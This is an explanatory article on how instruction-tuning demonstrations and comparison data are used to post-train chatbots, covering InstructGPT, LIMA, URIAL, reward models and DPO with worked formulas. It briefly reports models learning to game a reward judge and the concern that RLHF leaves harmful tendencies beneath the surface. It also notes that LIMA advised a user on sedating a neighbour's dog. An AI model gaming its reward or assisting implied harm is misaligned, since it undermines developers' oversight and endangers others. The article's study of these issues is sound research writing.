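# Instruction tuning and comparison data for chatbots: what each contributes to aligning models with human values

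## From text predictor to chatbot: the three kinds of data

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text a piece at a time. Developers make them in two phases. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code. During post-training, developers train it further on far smaller collections of examples that show how an assistant should behave.

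This second phase uses three kinds of data. Demonstrations pair an instruction with an answer for the model to imitate, and a collection of them that covers many tasks is called an instruction-tuning set. Comparisons record which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. Conversations are transcripts of several turns, either between a person and a chatbot or between people playing both parts. All three are used for alignment, which means making the model's behavior match what people want and, more ambitiously, what they value.

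### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual training text as a huge archive of web pages, supplemented with code repositories, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The training text runs to trillions of tokens, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion for the Allen Institute for AI's fully documented model of that name.

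Nothing in this procedure marks a question as something to answer, so a base model continues it like any other text. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, then an OpenAI researcher. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 (the base model OpenAI then sold access to) might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, because the first request could easily come from a list of writing exercises, where the next line would be another exercise.

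Real outputs look much the same. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and got three more story assignments. They asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, and got four options lettered A to D, as in an exam. (They picked these prompts to make the point, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.)

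So models often had the ability to answer, and the difficulty was getting them to use it. GPT-3's users did this by writing the opening of a document whose natural continuation was the text they wanted. A user who wanted a simple summary could paste in a passage and add that he had rephrased it for a second grader as follows. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic got assistant-like behaviour without extra training by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message.

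Some of the assistant's character also seems to predate post-training. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers took a pattern of internal activity that goes with assistant-like behaviour in two finished chat models and added it to the corresponding base models. The base models then tended to continue a self-description in the voice of a helpful kind of person. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly describes post-training as something that "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

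Prediction is still an inadequate goal, because the web contains careful explanations, confident errors and abuse, and even a perfect predictor would continue each with more of the same. Ouyang and colleagues call the next-token objective "misaligned". Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, calls it "largely orthogonal" to helpfulness, honesty and safety. Song's description is probably better, since the objective neither rewards nor punishes those qualities.

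### One request, three records

Here is the moon-landing request as it might appear in each kind of dataset (the wording is invented).

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Request: "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old." Answer: "A long time ago, three astronauts flew to the moon in a big rocket. Two of them climbed down a ladder and walked around in the dust. Then they all flew home." |
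| Comparison | The same request. Answer A: the one above. Answer B: "Apollo 11 performed its translunar injection burn on 16 July 1969." Judgement: A is better. |
| Conversation | The same request and an answer like A. The user then reports that the child wants to know why the astronauts didn't float away, and the chatbot explains that the moon pulls on people too, only more gently. No judgement. |

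The demonstration gives the model one answer to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of that answer, token by token, and uses the request only as context. In the training set that *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, only 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens count towards the training signal, because the rest are users' messages, system messages and the output of software tools. A demonstration also contains no bad answer, so a model can learn from it that A is a good answer without learning that B, which is accurate but useless to a six-year-old, is a poor one.

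A comparison shows a model "not just what to do but also what not to do", as Askell and colleagues put it. It doesn't show whether either response is good in absolute terms, because one can be better than the other even when both are bad.

Unlike single exchanges, conversations include follow-ups that make sense only in light of earlier messages, and they provide a sample of what people really ask. *Chat-Ghosting* (2025) draws on two well-known collections of conversations: OpenAssistant, a corpus of assistant conversations that people annotated, and ShareGPT, which gathers users' exchanges with chatbots. A raw transcript doesn't record whether its answers were good, so developers have to convert it before training. They can treat the chatbot's turns as demonstrations, or they can keep the users' messages and discard the replies. For one version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took about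 302,000 prompts from WildChat, a large set of chat logs, and replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

### The order of training: InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, announced in January 2022, set the pattern that most later chatbots follow. It is GPT-3 with post-training. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write and judge answers. These contractors are called "labellers" in the literature.

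The project needed instructions, but few people typed them into GPT-3 because it did not follow them. So labellers wrote the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some imitated uses that customers had named when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model on answers to these instructions, put it online in early 2021, and collected the prompts customers typed into its test page, after notifying them that their prompts might be used for training. The resulting data came in three sets.

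| Set | Training prompts | Written by labellers | From customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

These numbers are small, and the first includes repeated instructions, because the researchers often built several demonstrations from one instruction by changing the worked examples that accompanied it. The answers were also short. For the prompts that labellers wrote themselves, half of the demonstrations were 18 tokens or fewer. The rankings provide more data than their count suggests, since a ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.

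Training went in three steps:

1. SFT on the demonstrations turned GPT-3 into a model that usually answers. To choose among versions of it, the researchers relied on the scores of the reward model from step 2, because those predicted people's preferences better than the model's accuracy at predicting unseen demonstrations did.
2. The labellers ranked answers, most of them from SFT models, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. This is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, higher for the answers labellers would prefer.
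3. The SFT model then wrote answers to the third set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model towards higher scores. A penalty held it near a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference model. No person looked at these answers during training, which is why the third set needed no labels.

Steps 2 and 3 together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later methods, most notably direct preference optimisation (DPO), train on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The term "preference optimisation" covers both approaches.

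Instruction tuning comes first because comparisons are useful only if at least one of the answers is worth preferring, and a base model that replies to a request with more requests gives labellers little to choose between. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes the two stages as imitation "to establish form" and reinforcement "to push judgment".

Only about 8% of the customers' prompts were chat, and the typical training item was one prompt with one answer rather than a conversation.

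### What "aligned" means here, and who decides

Ouyang and colleagues use a framework close to that of Askell and colleagues, who call an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for information it lacks, and steers the user away from an ill-informed approach. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time, and does not misstate its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content and declines to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues chose the three words partly because they are easy to remember. They concede that the criteria conflict, that all are somewhat subjective, and that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts the framework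 among the most influential of its kind but notes that it defines its terms loosely.

The researchers could measure helpfulness, honesty and harm only approximately. They judged helpfulness mainly by which answer labellers preferred, but the labellers had not written the customers' prompts and had to guess the intention behind them. Measuring honesty requires comparing what a model states with what it believes, and nobody could determine GPT-3's beliefs, so the researchers measured truthfulness instead. They checked how often the model made up facts when it should have kept to a supplied text, and how it did on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. To measure harm, they first asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. They then asked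 narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant, and also ran standard tests of toxicity and bias.

The labellers also worked to different standards in training and evaluation. When producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were, in the researchers' words, "what we really care about". The standards differed because training a model to refuse requires deciding which requests to refuse in which setting, and the team left those decisions for later. Since the reward model learned from a different ordering of values than the evaluators used, InstructGPT's measured safety is rather weak evidence of what comparison data could achieve if labellers put safety first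 when making it.

Even with a single standard, labellers' ratings would only approximate human values. OpenAI's researchers chose labellers partly for agreeing with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They then wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, so a good part of the labellers' recorded preferences reflected what OpenAI had asked for. In a voluntary survey that 19 labellers answered, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Any two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Since only one person judged most comparisons, the data usually doesn't show where another labeller would have disagreed.

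Some evidence suggests that the ratings did not just reflect one team's quirks. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They came from the same two suppliers, though, so this is a modest test. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have matched the stated preferences of a specific group of people, as opposed to "any broader notion of 'human values'". Ratings are also limited because raters, whoever they are, see only a model's answers and not what produced them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) raises the concern that such techniques align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies to emerge in subtler situations.

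### The pipeline in 2026

Post-training still runs broadly from imitation to optimisation, but models now write most of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.15 million prompts for the SFT stage of Olmo 3's instruction-following version, roughly 170 times InstructGPT's number, and 260,000 for DPO. In many of the comparisons, nobody judged the answers. A large model wrote the preferred answer, a very small one wrote the rejected answer, and the developers assumed the large model's was better. Chang and colleagues describe an open recipe from Amazon that used 9.01 million demonstrations from 17 public datasets, several of which contain model-written answers. They commissioned no new human annotation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers generated SFT data mainly with two other companies' models.

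The boundaries between stages have also blurred. Olmo 3's developers mix instruction data into the last part of base-model training, so even the base model has seen some demonstrations. Three of the K2-Horizon models went through SFT after reinforcement learning, and the training of DeepSeek-R1, an influential Chinese reasoning model, alternated between the two.

The largest addition is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the program compares the result with the known answer or runs the tests, and the model receives a reward if it succeeds. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers who use such checks need no reward model, whose errors could mislead the training. Amazon orders the eight stages of its recipe largely by how reliable the reward is, with mathematics and code soon after SFT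 and RLHF last. Chang and colleagues wanted to minimize training against a reward that the model could learn to game, and a judge of open-ended quality is the easiest to game. They keep RLHF because no program can test qualities such as whether an explanation suits a six-year-old.

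## What instruction-tuning sets teach

### The SFT loss

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the objective of pretraining and applies it to the answer alone. Call the instruction x and the demonstrated answer y, with tokens y₁ to yₙ. Training reduces a number called the loss:

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability the model gives to the answer's second token, given the instruction and the first token. The lower the probability the model gives a token, the more that token adds to the loss, and a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. Surveys such as *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) call this loss cross-entropy.

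Suppose the instruction is "Who first walked on the moon?" and the demonstrated answer is "Neil Armstrong." With invented probabilities, the sum looks like this:

| Text | Counts towards the loss? | Probability before training | Adds to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first walked on the moon? | No | | |
| Neil | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Armstrong | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| . | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| A marker that ends the answer | Yes | 0.05 | 3.00 |

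The total is 4.22, and the end marker accounts for 71% of it. This model already had the fact, and it mostly has to learn to stop there instead of adding another quiz question.

The probabilities at any position add up to one, so raising the demonstrated token's probability lowers the probability of the others. Training lowers each other token's score in proportion to the probability the model currently gives it, regardless of whether the token would begin a true answer or a false one. At the first position, this rule applies equally to "Buzz", which would begin a false answer, and "It", which could begin a true one ("It was Neil Armstrong"). A demonstration therefore can't show a model what to avoid. Developers can demonstrate a refusal, but that only gives the model another answer to imitate.

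For the same reason, the loss is a poor guide to quality, since a good answer in different words can have a high loss. In InstructGPT's SFT stage, the loss on unseen demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because people's ratings kept rising.

### From academic tasks to open requests

The first large instruction-tuning sets reused data that researchers had built to test language software. A reading-comprehension dataset, for instance, contains thousands of questions with correct answers, and adding a written instruction turns each item into a demonstration. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, combine many datasets in this way. FLAN's sources include yes-or-no questions about a passage, trivia, and multiple-choice science questions. Super-NaturalInstructions covers more than 1,600 tasks. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering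 General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reports that a model trained on such a collection can generalise to tasks it was not trained on, which was the main attraction. The data was also cheap, and a program could grade the answers.

OpenAI tested how far this would get a model with real customers. Ouyang and colleagues took the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and trained one copy on about a million FLAN examples and another on about a million from T0. Labellers then rated the answers to customers' prompts. Both copies did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a good opening prompt. (OpenAI found that prompt through a small competition, in which two researchers each spent an hour trying out openings.)

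Both copies also did worse than the model OpenAI had trained on about 13,000 of its labellers' demonstrations. The paper calls the difference slight, but labellers preferred the FLAN model's answers to that model's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's only 26.8%. The gap with the finished InstructGPT was wider. Labellers preferred it to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, but InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF. The comparison with the demonstrations model therefore isolates the effect of the instruction data better, though it favoured OpenAI's data because labellers from the same team wrote the demonstrations and judged the results.

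Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result mainly to a mismatch between academic datasets and what people ask for. These datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers add that it is hard to get a wide enough variety of the inputs users care about from academic datasets, and suggest that the broadest model would train on both kinds of data.

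The mismatch is probably not the whole explanation, because models tuned on FLAN have since done badly on academic tests too. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) tuned ten base models on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. FLAN data made the models worse on most of 12 benchmarks, which included school-style exams and mathematics. The main exception was a question-answering test that FLAN draws on. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) recounts a sharper case, in which training a 13-billion-parameter model on Super-NaturalInstructions cut its score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 36.9 to 2.8. A plausible cause is that these sets train a model to answer immediately, without the intermediate steps that hard problems need.

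By 2023 most new sets consisted of open-ended requests with full answers. The best-known, Alpaca, has 52,000 examples, all written by an OpenAI model.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If training on 13,000 demonstrations can beat training on a million, demonstrations may teach a model little and mostly bring out what it learnt in pretraining. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during ...", and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

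To test this, they trained LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations and nothing else. They took 400 highly rated answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from Super-NaturalInstructions. They wrote the other 200 prompts and answers. The requests varied widely, but the answers all followed the style of a helpful assistant. For example, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were very short or written in the first person.

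Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. The figures were 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also usually beat a copy of the same base model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

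These results are impressive for 1,000 examples, but the percentages count ties in LIMA's favor. People preferred GPT-4's answer outright in 57% of cases. Most of the test prompts also came from the research team, and Zhou and colleagues admit that the people who wrote test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts.

The smaller experiments in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" bear more directly on how little data is needed. LIMA tuned 7-billion-parameter models on Stack Exchange answers and had ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 6. Filtering the answers for quality raised the grade by half a point, but using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not raise it further. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow's uniform how-to titles, though the two sites differ in other ways.

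The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from tests of multi-turn conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in ten live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues seem too few to teach a model how to converse, which suggests that it had already learned this in pretraining.

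Refusals transferred less reliably. LIMA's training set included 13 answers that partly or fully declined a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, it gave advice on a sedating drug to a user who wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog.

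### Does curation matter?

Zhou and colleagues credited careful selection for much of LIMA's success. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, selected examples by length alone. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one tuned on LIMA's data in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%. It also beat a model tuned on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had scored highest, even though GPT-3.5 had given most of the long answers only 3.5 out of 5.

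Zhao and colleagues point out that the two models wrote answers of similar length, so any preference AI judges have for long answers can't alone explain the win over LIMA. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, agreed with GPT-4. People told to ignore length preferred the long-answer model in 71% of 425 comparisons, but they were comparing it with a model tuned on all of Alpaca, not the one tuned on LIMA's data. The advantage also depended on the base model. LIMA's data stayed ahead on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 until the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the long answers.

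This is consistent with the hypothesis, since 1,000 examples were still enough, but it weakens the idea that they have to be hand-picked. Long answers may work because they contain more of the structure and detail that a chat model needs to imitate or, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, because they are harder to memorise.

### Bringing out an assistant with a prompt

If training only selects a style, a prompt should be able to do the same job. Lin and colleagues first looked at which tokens training changes. They had a chat model write 1,000 answers. At every position in each answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. For a Llama 2 pair, that token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that changed most were greetings, words such as "However", apologies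 and safety warnings, while names and facts mostly stayed the same.

URIAL is a prompting method that requires no training. It places a description of a good assistant and three example exchanges, totaling 1,011 tokens, before the user's question. In one example, a user asks for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the assistant clearly objects while offering sympathy and practical advice. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. The weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33 with URIAL, slightly below the official chat model's 4.47, but its safety score rose from 1.57 with a bare template to 4.29 with URIAL.

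A small share of changed tokens doesn't imply a small change in behaviour, because changing a few early tokens can change everything that follows. At each position, the base model was continuing text that the chat model had already begun, and an answer that opens with "I cannot" will go on very differently from one that opens with "Sure".

The prompting results also held up only partly. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, a second paper by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), tested URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores both replies out of 10.

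| Base model | With URIAL: first reply / follow-up | Official chat version: first reply / follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

The gap is widest for strong models and for follow-ups. But official versions have usually had preference optimisation and far more data, so the table doesn't measure the effect of SFT alone. To measure that, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples for prompting and SFT, varying the number from 3 to 4,000. With a few good examples, the two methods were almost level on first replies, but SFT was clearly better on follow-ups. Prompting did worse there partly because the examples in the prompt were all single exchanges. Turning them into two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

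The same researchers also found that a base model needs even less help than URIAL gives it. With no examples at all, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies, against 7.00 with URIAL, as long as the software always chose the most probable token and discouraged repetition. But examples, when used, convey more than tone. When the researchers shifted six example answers by one place, so that each good answer followed the wrong question, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Mismatched answers from the right category lowered the score less, which suggests that the model picks up the kind of answer a request calls for as well as the content.

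### What more examples add

The case against the hypothesis rests on tasks with right answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of demonstrations, up to 10,000, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps of reasoning. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

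P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b depends on the task and model. Under this law, each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 2^(1/b), so gains continue but get more expensive. (The law can only hold over a limited range, because accuracy can't pass 100%.)

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors nearly vanished after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew.

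They also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, asked to compare their answers using the LIMA paper's instructions, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24%. Much of the evidence for the hypothesis, including LIMA's and URIAL's results, consists of similar preferences or scores. A judge that prefers chatty wrong answers to terse correct ones will make style seem like nearly all there is to learn. LIMA's human judges saw few maths problems, so this problem probably affects that study less.

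To test whether SFT can add knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues trained a model on 100 news events from after its original training data ended, then asked it questions about them. After this training, the base model correctly answered 65% of direct questions and 37% of those that needed a further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed singer. A copy that had first learned from demonstrations to reason in steps reached 81% and 55%. So SFT can add facts, although the models still invented details about the events.

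The experiment gives weaker evidence about where the reasoning came from. Before either copy had seen the news, the step-by-step training raised the direct score from 8% to 32%. Its data contained nothing about the events, so facts about them can't have caused the rise. The copy was probably making better use of what it already had, which is closer to bringing out existing abilities than to teaching new ones.

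### Measuring superficiality in bits

Part of this dispute is about words, because Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that doesn't need them. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

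C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of adjustments to the parameters, all of which can be measured in bits. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find.

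With a program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 72.2% of GSM8K problems. Without a program, none of the three base models in the study scored above 29.6%. A 151-kilobyte program raised Olmo 3's score to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, small training sets among those of medium length, and stored parameter changes among the longest.

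This fits much of the evidence on both sides. Zhou and colleagues found that a few examples improve a model a lot, and Raghavendra and colleagues found that the last points of accuracy can take far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer a 2025 critique by Chen and colleagues, who tuned only a model's output layer, found that it still did poorly at maths, and concluded that learning to reason is not superficial. Changing the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so the poor maths results don't show that adaptation needs much information.

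Full post-training raised the best GSM8K score of SmolLM3, a small open model, and shortened the program needed to reach a good score. Of the programs the researchers tried, the best got the base version to 58.4% and was about 6 gigabytes long. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference to it. The researchers emphasise that post-training makes good performance easy to reach, but the higher score also matters. Some of that gain may be practice for the test, because the post-training data included GSM8K's own training problems.

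The definition doesn't account for how hard the program is to find or how important its effect is. An instruction to refuse dangerous requests takes up very few bits, but a developer would hardly call its effect superficial. Evidence that SFT adds little information therefore doesn't settle how much SFT matters for a model's safety or for the values the model expresses.

### Size, mixture and fit

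Harada and colleagues trained 1,070 models, varying the base model, dataset and training method. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, LIMA's hand-picked data gave no substantial advantage over random samples from Alpaca or UltraChat, a large set of model-written conversations. This agrees with the result on long answers.

The best predictor of improvement was how familiar the data already was to the base model, as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token and is low when the model predicts a text well. Datasets with lower perplexity generally produced larger gains, and perplexity predicted those gains better than answer length or topic similarity between the data and the test did. With only ten datasets, other differences between them could explain this correlation. Still, it fits the view that SFT works mostly by strengthening abilities the model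 already has.

Topic still mattered for specialist skills, with maths data helping most on maths and coding data on coding. The effect of mixing datasets was harder to predict, because two that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another. Enlarging a set from 1,000 to 20,000 examples moved the models only slightly on a map based on the probabilities they give to text. The map measures overall similarity, though, and a model can gain real skill at maths without moving far on it.

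Methods that pick examples for a stated goal often do well with a fraction of the data. LESS, one of the methods Schmidt and colleagues review, picks examples that would change the model's parameters in much the same way as a few samples of the target task. Training on the 5% it picked could beat training on the full set. Another method, S2L, matched the full set's results in mathematics with 11% of the data. But Schmidt and colleagues find no subset that is best for every purpose. Relevance to the target task matters most when the available data differs from it, and difficult examples are more useful when the budget allows training on many examples.

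Developers still use millions of demonstrations, such as the 2.15 million prompts for Olmo 3, years after 1,000 were enough for LIMA. This is partly because a general assistant has to do well at mathematics, coding, tool use and many other tasks, and its performance on each keeps improving with more examples long after it has learned to respond like an assistant.

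## What comparison datasets add

Each demonstration is only a text for the model to imitate, however many it sees. Learning from comparisons needs a different loss, and most of the benefits and problems of comparisons follow from how that loss works.

### From a ranking to a reward model

Ranking K answers to a prompt gives K(K−1)/2 comparison pairs, so InstructGPT's labellers, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, produced 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs overlap because each answer appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, doing well on its training pairs but worse on new ones. They solved this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together. This also saved computing time because the reward model processed each answer only once.

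To turn pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual one, a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

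P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and larger differences give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so the reward model learns to estimate them. For a pair in which the labeller preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), its loss is:

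L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model scores the child-friendly explanation of the moon landing 1.7 and the one about the translunar injection burn 0.5. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the child-friendly answer is 77%. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is 0.26, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the labeller chose the other answer, the loss is 1.46, and training moves the scores closer together, with a push about three times as strong.

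A reward model's raw scores have no natural zero, because only the difference between two responses' scores matters, and adding 100 to both would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for the 175-billion-parameter chatbot, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

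### From scores to a changed model

PPO then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores from the reward model. What it tries to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the chatbot's own answers, is:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot now gives the answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The second term is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its size. If an answer has become 7.4 times as likely as it was, the logarithm is 2, and with β = 0.1 the answer loses 0.2 points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the chatbot could settle on a few high-scoring answers and lose its variety.

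PPO alone made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some academic tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing pretraining text into the PPO stage, and labellers liked the resulting model just as much.

DPO aims at the same target without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result, that the chatbot which maximises the quantity above is:

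π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the best chatbot takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

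Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so they share Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the chatbot and the reference model:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has so far made the preferred answer 7.4 times as likely as in the reference model and the rejected answer one-twentieth as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are about +2 and −3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that a labeller favours the preferred answer, and the loss is 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were 0, the predicted chance was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

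Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step's size depends on the probability the model still gives to the wrong order (38% in this example), so pairs it already orders correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

However, the loss depends only on the margin. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5, even though the preferred answer is now less likely than before training.

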